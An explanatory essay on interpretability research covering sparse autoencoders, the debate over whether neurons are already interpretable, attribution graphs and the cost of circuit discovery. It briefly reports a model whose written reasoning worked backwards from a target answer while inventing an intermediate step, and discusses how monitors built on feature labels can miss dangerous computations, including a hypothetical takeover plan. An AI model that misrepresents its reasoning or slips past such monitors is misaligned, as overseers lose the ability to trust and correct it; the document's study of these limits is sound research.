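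In 2023, a team at OpenAI tried to measure how common clear meanings are among the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. For each neuron, GPT-4 read passages of text marked with the neuron's activations and proposed a short description of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then predicted the activations from the description alone, and the researchers compared the predictions with the real values. The descriptions captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, according to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

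Human judgements of individual neurons have given mixed results. For *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a rater scored neurons from a small language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* summarises earlier work in which people quickly found a clear hypothesis for 35% of neurons in ordinary models, and for 60% after a change to the function that each neuron applies.

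Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as one meaning. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and dogs. The neuron has one meaning if the researcher is thinking about mammals and two if the researcher is thinking about species.

### More features than neurons

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been the superposition hypothesis, under which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a network represents internally, such as "this text is about electricity".

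The activations of *d* neurons form a list of *d* numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with *d* dimensions. If every feature had its own neuron, the network could store only *d* features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) shows how to fit three colours into two neurons instead:

- red = (1, 0)
- green = (−1/2, √3/2)
- blue = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The three arrows point as far apart as they can on a flat surface. The first neuron's value is 1 for red and −1/2 for green or blue, so it responds to all three colours.

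A later layer can recover the colours. For each colour, it multiplies the two activations by that colour's two numbers, adds the results, and sets a negative total to zero. If only red is present, the reading for red is 1 and the others are zero. If red and green are both present, the activations are (1/2, √3/2), and the readings are 1/2 for red, 1/2 for green and zero for the third colour. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero. The arrangement therefore works only when few features are active at once. This is plausible for language, since a sentence is usually about only a few topics.

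A space with *d* dimensions holds only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold many more that are almost at right angles, and far more as *d* grows. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how close they are to perpendicular. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. One way to build a set in which every cosine stays between −ε and ε is to fill each direction's *d* positions at random with either 1/√*d* or −1/√*d*. The cosine between two of these directions is then the average of *d* random values of +1 or −1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that it falls outside the limits is at most 2exp(−ε²*d*/2).

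A set of *N* directions has fewer than *N*²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs outside the limits is less than *N*²exp(−ε²*d*/2). If that number is no more than 1, at least one set must have no such pairs at all. This holds whenever

*N* ≤ exp(ε²*d*/4).

GPT-3, a model from 2020, passes lists of *d* = 12,288 numbers between its layers. With ε = 0.1, which keeps every angle within about six degrees of a right angle, the formula gives exp(30.72), or about 2 × 10¹³ directions.

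This calculation shows only what is possible, not that any network stores features this way. A network also couldn't use all these directions freely, because small overlaps add up. If 20 active features each have a cosine of 0.1 with an absent feature, the absent feature gets a reading of 2, twice what it would get if it alone were active.

Polysemantic neurons alone don't prove superposition either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that rotating a set of perpendicular feature directions can also produce them. For instance, two features could have the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are perpendicular, so the features do not interfere.

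### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is real, researchers have to separate the features before they can study them. The main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For a list of activations *x*, it computes

*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

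Here *f* lists how strongly each feature is active, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. *x̂* is the SAE's reconstruction of *x*. Each column of *W*₂ is one feature's direction. Training adjusts *W*₁, *W*₂, *b*₁ and *b*₂ to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises active features, with weight λ. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the feature values tiny and the directions long.

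In an example with the three colours as the dictionary and λ = 0.1, the two neurons' activations are (2, 0.1). With *f* = (2, 0, 0), the reconstruction is (2, 0), the squared error is 0.01, the penalty is 0.2, and the loss is 0.21. The SAE could get the same reconstruction from *f* = (3, 1, 1), because equal amounts of the three colours cancel out, but the penalty would then be 0.5 and the loss 0.51. Training therefore favours the simpler description, "red". However, lowering the first value of *f* = (2, 0, 0) to 1.95 makes the reconstruction slightly worse but reduces the loss to 0.2075, so an SAE of this kind tends to underestimate how active a feature is.

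After training, a person or another language model labels each feature by looking at the text that activates it. Bricken and colleagues extracted more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons. The median feature scored 12 on the scale where the median neuron had scored zero.

### The large dictionaries of 2024

In May 2024, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The largest of its three dictionaries had about 34 million features. *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* (Lee, 2024) describes features for immunology, coding errors and the Golden Gate Bridge, and others associated with deception and bomb-making. When Anthropic strengthened the bridge feature, the model could hardly talk about anything but the bridge, which showed that the feature affected its behaviour.

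OpenAI followed in June with a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4, some of which were hard to label. Willison (2024) tried the public viewer and found a feature that seemed to combine God's approval, telling a doctor about one's prescriptions, and information passed to the Admiralty. All three could loosely be described as reporting to an authority, but it is hard to know whether the network groups them for that reason.

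Both dictionaries also missed much of what was in the activations. Anthropic reported that its reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that the best SAEs of the time typically caused a loss of this size or worse, sometimes equivalent to a hundredfold cut in training compute, even when researchers inserted one SAE at one layer. Bushnaq argued that the usual way of reporting results understated the damage. A model's prediction error becomes harder to reduce as it falls, so a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes much more training than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. An SAE could therefore miss half of a model's features and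 still add only a little to the error.

The missing part matters for safety because nobody knows what is in it. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, as suggesting that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

### Why the dictionaries disappointed

Many of the features were dead, meaning that no input activated them. ReLU makes this hard to reverse because, while a feature's value is zero, small changes to its weights do not affect the loss, so training does not adjust them. About 65% of the features in Anthropic's largest dictionary were dead. OpenAI reduced the share to 7% in its own by changing its training method, so dead features are mostly a waste of computing power that better engineering can limit.

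Feature splitting is harder to fix. A small dictionary might have one feature for power lines, while a larger one has separate features for overhead lines, buried cables and lines brought down by storms. All of these may be reasonable descriptions, but the list of features depends on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chose, so an engineer cannot get a single count of the concepts in a model.

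Absorption is more dangerous because it makes a label unreliable. It happens when a specific feature activates in place of a general one in some of the cases the general one should cover. For example, a grid assistant might have one feature for "this line is near its limit" and another for Line 7, a line that appears in many documents. When Line 7 nears its limit, both features should be active. If their directions are perpendicular and each has strength 1, the penalty is 2λ. A single combined feature pointing halfway between them needs a strength of only √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training can therefore create a "Line 7 is near its limit" feature and leave the general one inactive in that case. Someone who monitored the general feature would get correct warnings for every line except Line 7.

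The dictionaries are also unstable. An SAE's parameters start out random, so two runs on the same data can end with different features. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose compared dictionaries of about 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B, and only about 30% of the features appeared in more than one run. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams' maps of the same model also disagreed, and that in practical work the maps generally did no better than simpler methods. Features that appear in every run may still correspond to something real in the network, but identifying them takes more than one dictionary.

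In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on language models whose parameters were still random, and the features got interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. A random network has learned nothing, so these features must reflect patterns in the text that went into it. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* (the title alludes to a brain-imaging study that found "activity" in a dead fish), one commenter reports that other researchers accepted the result but traced part of it to the automated labelling. Some SAE features may still be meaningful, but a high score is weak evidence of this unless researchers also test a random network, or change the feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

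### The case against superposition

Nick Cammarata did much to establish the view that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous and started the OpenAI project that explained 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons. Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026, arguing that the field had misread its own evidence.

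Cammarata looked again at the pictures that activate the famous neuron and noticed within seconds that they contain a V shape. A cat's pointed face has one, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata later revised the essay to say that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is their common feature.

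Cammarata also reinterprets the original example of superposition. The 2020 paper described a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and explained this as the network storing the feature where later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published example.

The last layer of InceptionV1 was hard to understand, which Cammarata attributes to its design. With an improved architecture but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts. One neuron might respond to all kinds of car, while a larger network would have separate neurons for particular kinds. This is evidence against the idea that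 networks pack unrelated things together when they run out of neurons, since the small versions would then have been full of odd mixtures.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the superposition hypothesis, at least in image models, but it does not rule out a mixture of explanations for the original network. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found that SAEs could split some of that network's polysemantic neurons into clearer features and recover curve detectors that researchers had not found among the neurons.

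### How a neuron collects meanings

Cammarata proposes recursive generalization in place of superposition. In this account, a neuron first responds to one pattern, and during training its response extends to related cases, then to cases related to those. For example, one neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might miss this history and think that it had two unrelated meanings.

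If a neuron has several meanings, superposition predicts that knowing one gives almost no clue to the others, because features share a neuron when they rarely occur together. Recursive generalization predicts that the meanings form a chain a researcher can follow. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an example from the essay in which a neuron responded to "pr", to some encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text. When decoded, the addresses also contained "pr" words.

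The obvious danger is that a clever reader can find a connection between almost any set of things. Hyperdimensional illustrates the theory with an invented neuron that responds to red sports cars, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin. Italy produces all of these, but so do several other countries. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a 2021 experiment that supports this worry. The inputs that most activated a random direction formed a coherent pattern about as often as those that most activated a real neuron.

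A description is more convincing if it predicts cases other than those it was based on. The V-shape explanation does reasonably well on this test, since it accounts for both the pool tables and the snail's shell. The companion paper by Cammarata's colleagues, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), puts more emphasis on such tests. It evaluates descriptions partly by using them to predict a neuron's activations and to create new inputs that should activate it, and concludes that neurons are predictable and can be described concisely.

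### Why 1.7% and 90% are not comparable

Cammarata's main figures for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Neurons in this kind of model can have positive or negative activations, and the audit counts each sign as a separate pole. About 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

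It is tempting to conclude that the share of neurons researchers understand rose from 1.7% to 90% in three years. But the studies measured different things:

| What researchers counted | Network | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons whose explanation predicted over half of the variance | GPT-2 XL | 1.7% |
| Neurons for which a person quickly found a clear hypothesis | Ordinary models in the SoLU study | 35% |
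| Neurons with one main meaning | GPT-2 XL, sample of 500 | About 70% |
| Neuron poles with one main job | Qwen3-32B | About 90% |

The 2023 test was much stricter because an explanation had to predict a neuron's activation. A neuron can fail this test and still have one obvious function. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Suppose that, across 100 passages, its activation is 10 for the only one about the Titanic, 2 for 40 about other ships, and 0 for the rest. The explanation "mentions the Titanic" accounts for at most 47% of the variance, so the neuron counts as unexplained. In the newer audit, it could count as having one main function with a related offshoot.

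Counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles also raises the figure. If the positive activations indicate French text and the negative ones indicate football, the neuron has two unrelated meanings, but each pole has one. The result depends, too, on how many weak activations the researcher includes. Cammarata says that looking only at strong activations brings the share that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%, though in small samples. Cammarata treats all such scores as rough, and the essay includes one because early readers felt lost without a number.

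Cammarata's new audit of GPT-2 XL, described in Hindustan Times, is the closest thing to a fair comparison. With modern AI tools, about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning. Sampling error would be about four percentage points either way. OpenAI examined the same network in 2023, so the increase from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools and a more lenient definition, though how much each contributed is unknown. Newer models and the switch from neurons to poles may each account for some of the remaining difference between 70% and 90%.

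Even 90% would leave a lot unexplained. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so 2–4% is about 65,000 to 130,000 poles that nobody yet understands.

### What other researchers made of it

Some reactions were ecstatic. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon said the essay might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. Interpretability specialists were generally calmer, according to a post Mowshowitz quotes. Mowshowitz calls the work a solid contribution that is overstated in some ways, and objects to treating 1.7% and 90% as the same measurement.

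Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Nanda thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He also doubts that understanding some of what neurons do guarantees a complete picture. In Hindustan Times, he gives the deliberately silly example of a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world whenever a neuron for socks is also active. Correct labels for both neurons would not reveal the plan.

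The best independent support comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), work done in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the word "John" more likely both in a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs. An automated description of when it activates, of the kind researchers have often relied on, did not mention John.

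This finding covers only the concepts a neuron contributes "at once", so a neuron that contributed one concept in one passage and an unrelated concept in another would still pass. That may be enough for a researcher tracing how a model produced a particular answer, but it is not enough for control-room operators who want to give a neuron a permanent label and raise an alarm whenever it becomes active.

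Labels also depend on the text that researchers use to find them. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that one purpose of interpretability was to anticipate problems in unfamiliar situations. Labels based on ordinary text, like behavioural tests, may therefore not hold in those situations. The post also points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the findings apply to their models, whose designs are secret.

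Researchers can also test a label by changing the labelled neurons and checking how the model's output changes. Goodfire tested Qwen3-32B on a riddle whose answer is Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*. Removing a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons changed the model's answer to Simba, the hero, and cut the probability of "Scar" to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons left it at 0.91. The group matters to the answer, but Yavuz (2026) shows in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* that such experiments can mislead.

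Yavuz asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to choose a country's capital from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons seem to supply a constant signal that the model needs, with no sign that they carry information about any particular capital. Their activations were almost the same for every question, and replacing them with activations from questions about other countries hardly changed the model's preference. The zeroing test alone could have led a researcher to conclude that these neurons store facts about capitals.

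A second experiment used two-step riddles like the one about Scar. Copying in the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question, such as who the main character of *The Lion King* is, made three small models start with that question's answer in 26 of 32 riddles. Copying the activations of random neurons never had this effect. Some groups of neurons therefore carry specific content, and swapping in activations from other questions is a better way to identify them than removing neurons and comparing the result with removing random ones.

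Such small groups may not be the norm. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of at most 128 neurons that were both necessary and sufficient, within at least one layer, for the model's behaviour. It found them for behaviours such as grammatical agreement, copying and arithmetic. The groups passed these tests on only 10.3% of new prompts, though a better search might find more.

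Tigges and colleagues also argue that only a few neurons matter at any moment. They tested a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the blocks of neurons. For each token, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the selected blocks and set the rest to zero. They left one block, which is always on, unchanged. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

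inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has about 35 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was about 20 times as high. Even if every neuron had a clear label, a researcher would have far more of them to consider when explaining a single word from the larger model.

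## Why do named parts not add up to an explanation of the whole?

Even with a correct label for every neuron, an engineer could not explain a model's decisions. Suppose a grid assistant approves an outage while its neurons for "storm" and "line near its limit" are both active. The engineer cannot tell from the labels whether the storm counted for or against approval, or whether it affected the decision at all. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes reverse engineering as splitting a network into parts, describing the parts, and validating the descriptions. To explain a decision, researchers also have to work out how the parts affect one another.

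### Changing one activation at a time

A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out one identifiable computation. The standard way to look for one is activation patching, which, as in the earlier grid example, copies activations from one prompt into another. To find a whole circuit, researchers choose a score, such as the probability that the assistant answers "reject", and replace one component's activation at a time. They note how the score changes, undo the replacement, and repeat the test with the next component. The effect of a component is then

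effect = score with the replacement − score without it.

If replacing one neuron's activation cuts the probability of "reject" from 0.9 to 0.3, the neuron probably carries information about the line's load. Researchers keep the components with large effects and check whether these alone reproduce the behaviour.

Testing components one at a time can miss a backup. If either of two neurons is enough to trigger a rejection, replacing just one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. Researchers would notice their role only by replacing both at once.

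### A map of one answer

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic present a way to trace many connections together. They first train a replacement model, a more readable stand-in that swaps the original model's blocks of neurons for features that imitate what those blocks compute. As in a sparse autoencoder, only a few features are active at a time. The largest replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for each token.

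For a smaller, 18-layer model, the best stand-in chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest predictions. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add correction terms, called error nodes, to supply what the features miss. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The corrected stand-in then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt.

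With the attention patterns fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

influence of A on B = activation of A × weight from A to B.

If feature A has an activation of 2 and its connection to feature B has a weight of 1.5, A adds 3 to B's input. An attribution graph shows active features as points and the influences between them as arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the weaker points and arrows. This typically leaves a tenth of the points and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. Researchers then group related features by hand.

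In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised the answer from similar sentences, or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that prompt the model to name a capital, and these combine with the Texas features to favour "Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut as well as the two-step route.

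The graph describes the stand-in, so the researchers tested it by changing activations in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", as expected if it looks up the capital of whichever state it has identified.

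This is good evidence for the two-step route, but it comes from a simple prompt on which the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Where the map is blank

Some failures follow from how the method works. It copies the model's attention patterns, so it does not explain why the model attended to one token rather than another. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, and it correctly picked option B, 1945. The graph showed an active feature marking B as the correct answer, but not how the model determined that 1945 was correct.

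Another problem is that nobody can interpret the error nodes. When Ameisen and colleagues asked the model for password-stealing software, using scrambled spelling and capitals, it refused. Nearly all the nodes in the part of the graph for the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal. Safety engineers often need an explanation most when the input is strange.

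A feature can also matter because it is inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, but familiar names suppress them. If the model invents an answer, part of the explanation may be that these features were inactive when they should have been active. The graph normally includes only active features, so a researcher who wants to add the relevant inactive ones has to find them among tens of millions.

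The stand-in may also reach the same answer as the model through different steps. When the researchers made the same change in both, the effects one layer later pointed in fairly similar directions (a cosine of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over the following layers.

Finding nothing suspicious with such a method is weak evidence of safety, as Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the method would reveal a dangerous computation a quarter of the time when one is present, and never raised a false alarm. An engineer who put the chance of such a computation at 10% should lower it only to 7.7% after a clean result (0.075 / 0.975).

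### The cost of testing everything

Researchers could avoid the stand-in by testing every component of the original model directly, but this is slow in a very large network. Consider a model with 400 billion parameters and 5 million neurons, a prompt of 1,000 tokens, and a computer that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so one test needs

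2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 1,000 = 8 × 10¹⁴ operations,

or 0.8 seconds. Testing every neuron singly takes 4 million seconds, or about 46 days. There are about 12.5 trillion pairs of neurons, and testing them all would take roughly 300,000 years.

This assumes that each test replaces a neuron's activations on all 1,000 tokens at once. Testing each neuron separately on each token would take about 127 years. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count this way and get 2.7 billion components for a 1,024-token prompt to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. All these figures are for a single pair of prompts, and researchers usually average over many pairs.

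With a thousand computers, the simplest version would take a little over an hour instead of 46 days, but the pairs would still take about 300 years. Covering larger groups of neurons is infeasible, even though a circuit can easily depend on ten neurons acting together.

### What the shortcuts miss

In practice, researchers estimate most effects from the network's gradient, which measures how much the score would change if an activation changed very slightly. The shortcut, called attribution patching, assumes that the effect stays proportional for larger changes:

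estimated effect = change in activation × gradient.

Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the step that computes gradients, give an estimate for every component. In the example above, this would take a few seconds instead of 46 days. Researchers can then run the real test on the components with the largest estimates. This removes false alarms but misses any component whose estimate was wrongly small.

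Kramár and colleagues identified two causes of such misses. The first is a response that is flat at the starting point and steep further on. For example, if attention to a token follows the S-shaped curve 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) and *x* falls from 7 to −7, attention drops from 99.9% to 0.1%. But the curve is almost flat at 7, with a gradient of 0.0009, so the shortcut predicts a drop of only about 1.3 percentage points.

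The second cause is cancellation. If a component raises the score by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, its true effect is 1. Overestimating the decrease by 10% gives an estimate of 0.1, a tenth of the true effect. Kramár and colleagues reduced both problems by recomputing the attention step exactly and by blocking the gradient one layer at a time. They also proposed testing random groups of the remaining components to estimate how much the shortcut might still miss.

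The remaining errors can be large. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the basic shortcut with real tests in 14 model-task combinations, using models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, the shortcut underestimated the effect of one attention head, a unit that moves information between tokens, by a factor of 4.4. The head ranked seventh by true effect but 27th by estimated effect, so a researcher who kept the top 20 estimates would have left it out of the circuit.

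Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a change, and add a term for the curvature of that response:

corrected effect = change × gradient + ½ × (change)² × curvature.

The correction moved the GPT-2 head up to 12th place. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, it cut the error from 20% to 8% on a task that involves identifying which person a sentence refers to. Applying it in five smaller steps cut the error to under 4%. On factual recall in the same model, five steps reduced the error only from 53% to 49%. In one small model, a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error. The type of task seems to matter more than the size of the model, since factual recall had errors above 40% in every model tested.

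### How hard is it to find the smallest circuit?

Even with better estimates, researchers would still have to choose which components belong together. Usually they want the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour, because a person can understand ten neurons more easily than a million. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how the difficulty of such problems grows with the size of the network.

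Testing every combination of neurons soon becomes impossible. A network of 20 neurons has about a million subsets, and one of 40 has about a trillion. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a circuit below a given size that reproduces the network's output on even one input is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time unless a widely held assumption of computer science (P ≠ NP) is false. Finding a circuit that works on all inputs is harder still. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and efficient methods cannot guarantee a good approximation under any of the five definitions the researchers considered. They obtained similar results for finding a small set of neurons whose removal or replacement changes the output.

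The proofs concern networks made only of ordinary neurons. Transformers contain blocks of such neurons, so the results are also relevant to the search for neuron-level circuits in language models.

NP-hardness is a worst-case result. No efficient algorithm works for every network, but training might produce networks in which small circuits are easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues consider this possible, although they think the experimental evidence so far is against it. The single-input version of the problem can also be translated into a well-studied logic problem, which existing software often handles well in practice. Checking a proposed circuit on a particular input still takes only one run.

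A more modest goal can take very little computation. Adolfi and colleagues define a quasi-minimal circuit as one that reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron whose removal breaks it. To find one, a researcher could put 5 million neurons in any order and switch off the first half. If the output stays the same, they switch off more, and if it changes, fewer. As long as switching off everything changes the output, repeated halving finds a breaking point in at most 23 tests, or less than 20 seconds on the computer in the earlier example. The search is fast because it doesn't have to remove every unnecessary neuron, so the resulting circuit could still contain millions that do nothing useful.

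Adolfi and colleagues think that common search methods, which remove components one at a time when doing so barely changes the behaviour, work partly because they solve this easier problem. That would also explain why the circuits are often larger than necessary and fail on new inputs. Other researchers are trying to replace tests with proofs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), for example, pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

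### When several explanations fit

Even a tiny network can have more than one correct-looking circuit. Suppose a network should raise an alarm when exactly one of two parallel power lines is out. Its inputs *a* and *b* are 1 if the line is out and 0 otherwise. It has four neurons, and as before ReLU turns negative numbers into zero:

*n*₁ = ReLU(*a* − *b*)

*n*₂ = ReLU(*b* − *a*)

*n*₃ = ReLU(*a* + *b*)

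*n*₄ = ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1)

total = ½(*n*₁ + *n*₂) + ½(*n*₃ − 2*n*₄)

The alarm sounds if the total is above ¼. When exactly one line is out, each of the two pairs of neurons contributes ½. When both or neither are out, each pair contributes zero. Either pair alone is therefore enough to get every answer right. A researcher who finds the first pair will report that the network compares the two lines, and one who finds the second will report that it counts the lines that are out and cancels the alarm at two.

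The difference matters in unusual cases. If both lines are out and a faulty sensor reports *a* as 2, the first pair contributes ½ and the second −½, so the alarm stays silent, whereas the researcher who found only the first pair would have predicted an alarm.

Méloux and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation, and found many incompatible circuits that fit the same network. A single circuit could also have several interpretations. Large models can have at least as many competing explanations, because they often compute an answer in several ways at once. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes on almost every prompt they studied, including the one about Dallas.

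If two explanations predict the same behaviour in every condition an operator cares about, researchers can use either. But the conditions control room operators care about most include some that nobody has tested.

### Behaviour that unfolds over thousands of tokens

An attribution graph explains one token of output, but real advice is many tokens long, and an early choice can determine what comes later. Lindsey and colleagues found an example in a rhyming couplet. Features for "rabbit" were active before Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line, which ended in that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found such planning in about half of the poems they examined.

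A couplet has only a few words between the plan and the result. When the method works, an experienced researcher can usually understand the overall picture in one token's graph within one or two hours. At that rate, explaining a 30-token recommendation to a control room would take 30 to 60 hours. Explaining the 2,000 tokens of reasoning an agent writes before it acts would take 2,000 to 4,000 hours, or one to two years of full-time work. Many tokens are routine and need no study, but a researcher would first have to identify them.

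The model's own written reasoning might provide a way around this, since anyone can read it, but it can be misleading. Lindsey and colleagues also found a case where the written steps looked like an ordinary calculation, but the model had started from a target answer and worked backwards, making up an intermediate result that would lead to it.

### No answer key

Researchers cannot directly measure how accurate a method's explanations of a large language model are, because nobody knows the correct explanation. Zhang and Wang, for instance, measure the gradient shortcut's error against activation patching. If replacing one activation at a time misses a backup neuron, the shortcut's estimate can match the patching results perfectly and still be wrong about how the model works.

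Addition is one of the few cases where researchers can fully check what a feature represents. Ameisen and colleagues ran every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99, 10,000 in all, and saw exactly when each feature was active. They found that many of their original labels, based on samples of text, were wrong. One feature responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, but they had labeled it as representing sums ending in 5, because such a pair is usually followed by a result ending in 5 in text. The researchers ask how much worse the mistakes must be for dozens of slightly different features about refusing a request, where no complete check exists.

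Researchers can also test their methods on artificial networks whose circuits they already know. A method that fails there is probably unreliable, but success does not guarantee that it will work on a network that learned its structure from ordinary text.

### Which obstacles come with size

Very large networks make some of these problems much worse, while others are already present in small ones.

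| Obstacle | In a small network | Effect of more parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Testing every neuron on one prompt | About nine seconds for GPT-2's smallest version | Rises to weeks |
| Testing every pair | About two days for the same model | Rises to hundreds of thousands of years |
| Finding the smallest circuit | Possible by brute force for a few dozen neurons | Grows explosively in the worst case |
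| Errors in gradient estimates | 18–44% in GPT-2 | No clear trend; 20–61% at 8–9 billion |
| Several explanations that fit | Already common | More room for parallel routes |
| Long outputs | Present | Depends on length, not parameters |
| No answer key | Researchers can build networks with known circuits | Complete checks rarely possible |

The first two rows use the same computer and prompt length as before. Faster computers and better algorithms would help most with the problems in the upper half of the table. A researcher could not use them to tell which of two explanations is right if both pass the same tests.

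### Networks built to be readable

Developers could instead train networks that are easier to understand from the start. In November 2025, OpenAI presented transformers trained with most weights forced to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. Cutting every neuron's inputs from 10,000 to ten, for example, reduces the number of two-step paths leading to a neuron from 100 million to 100.

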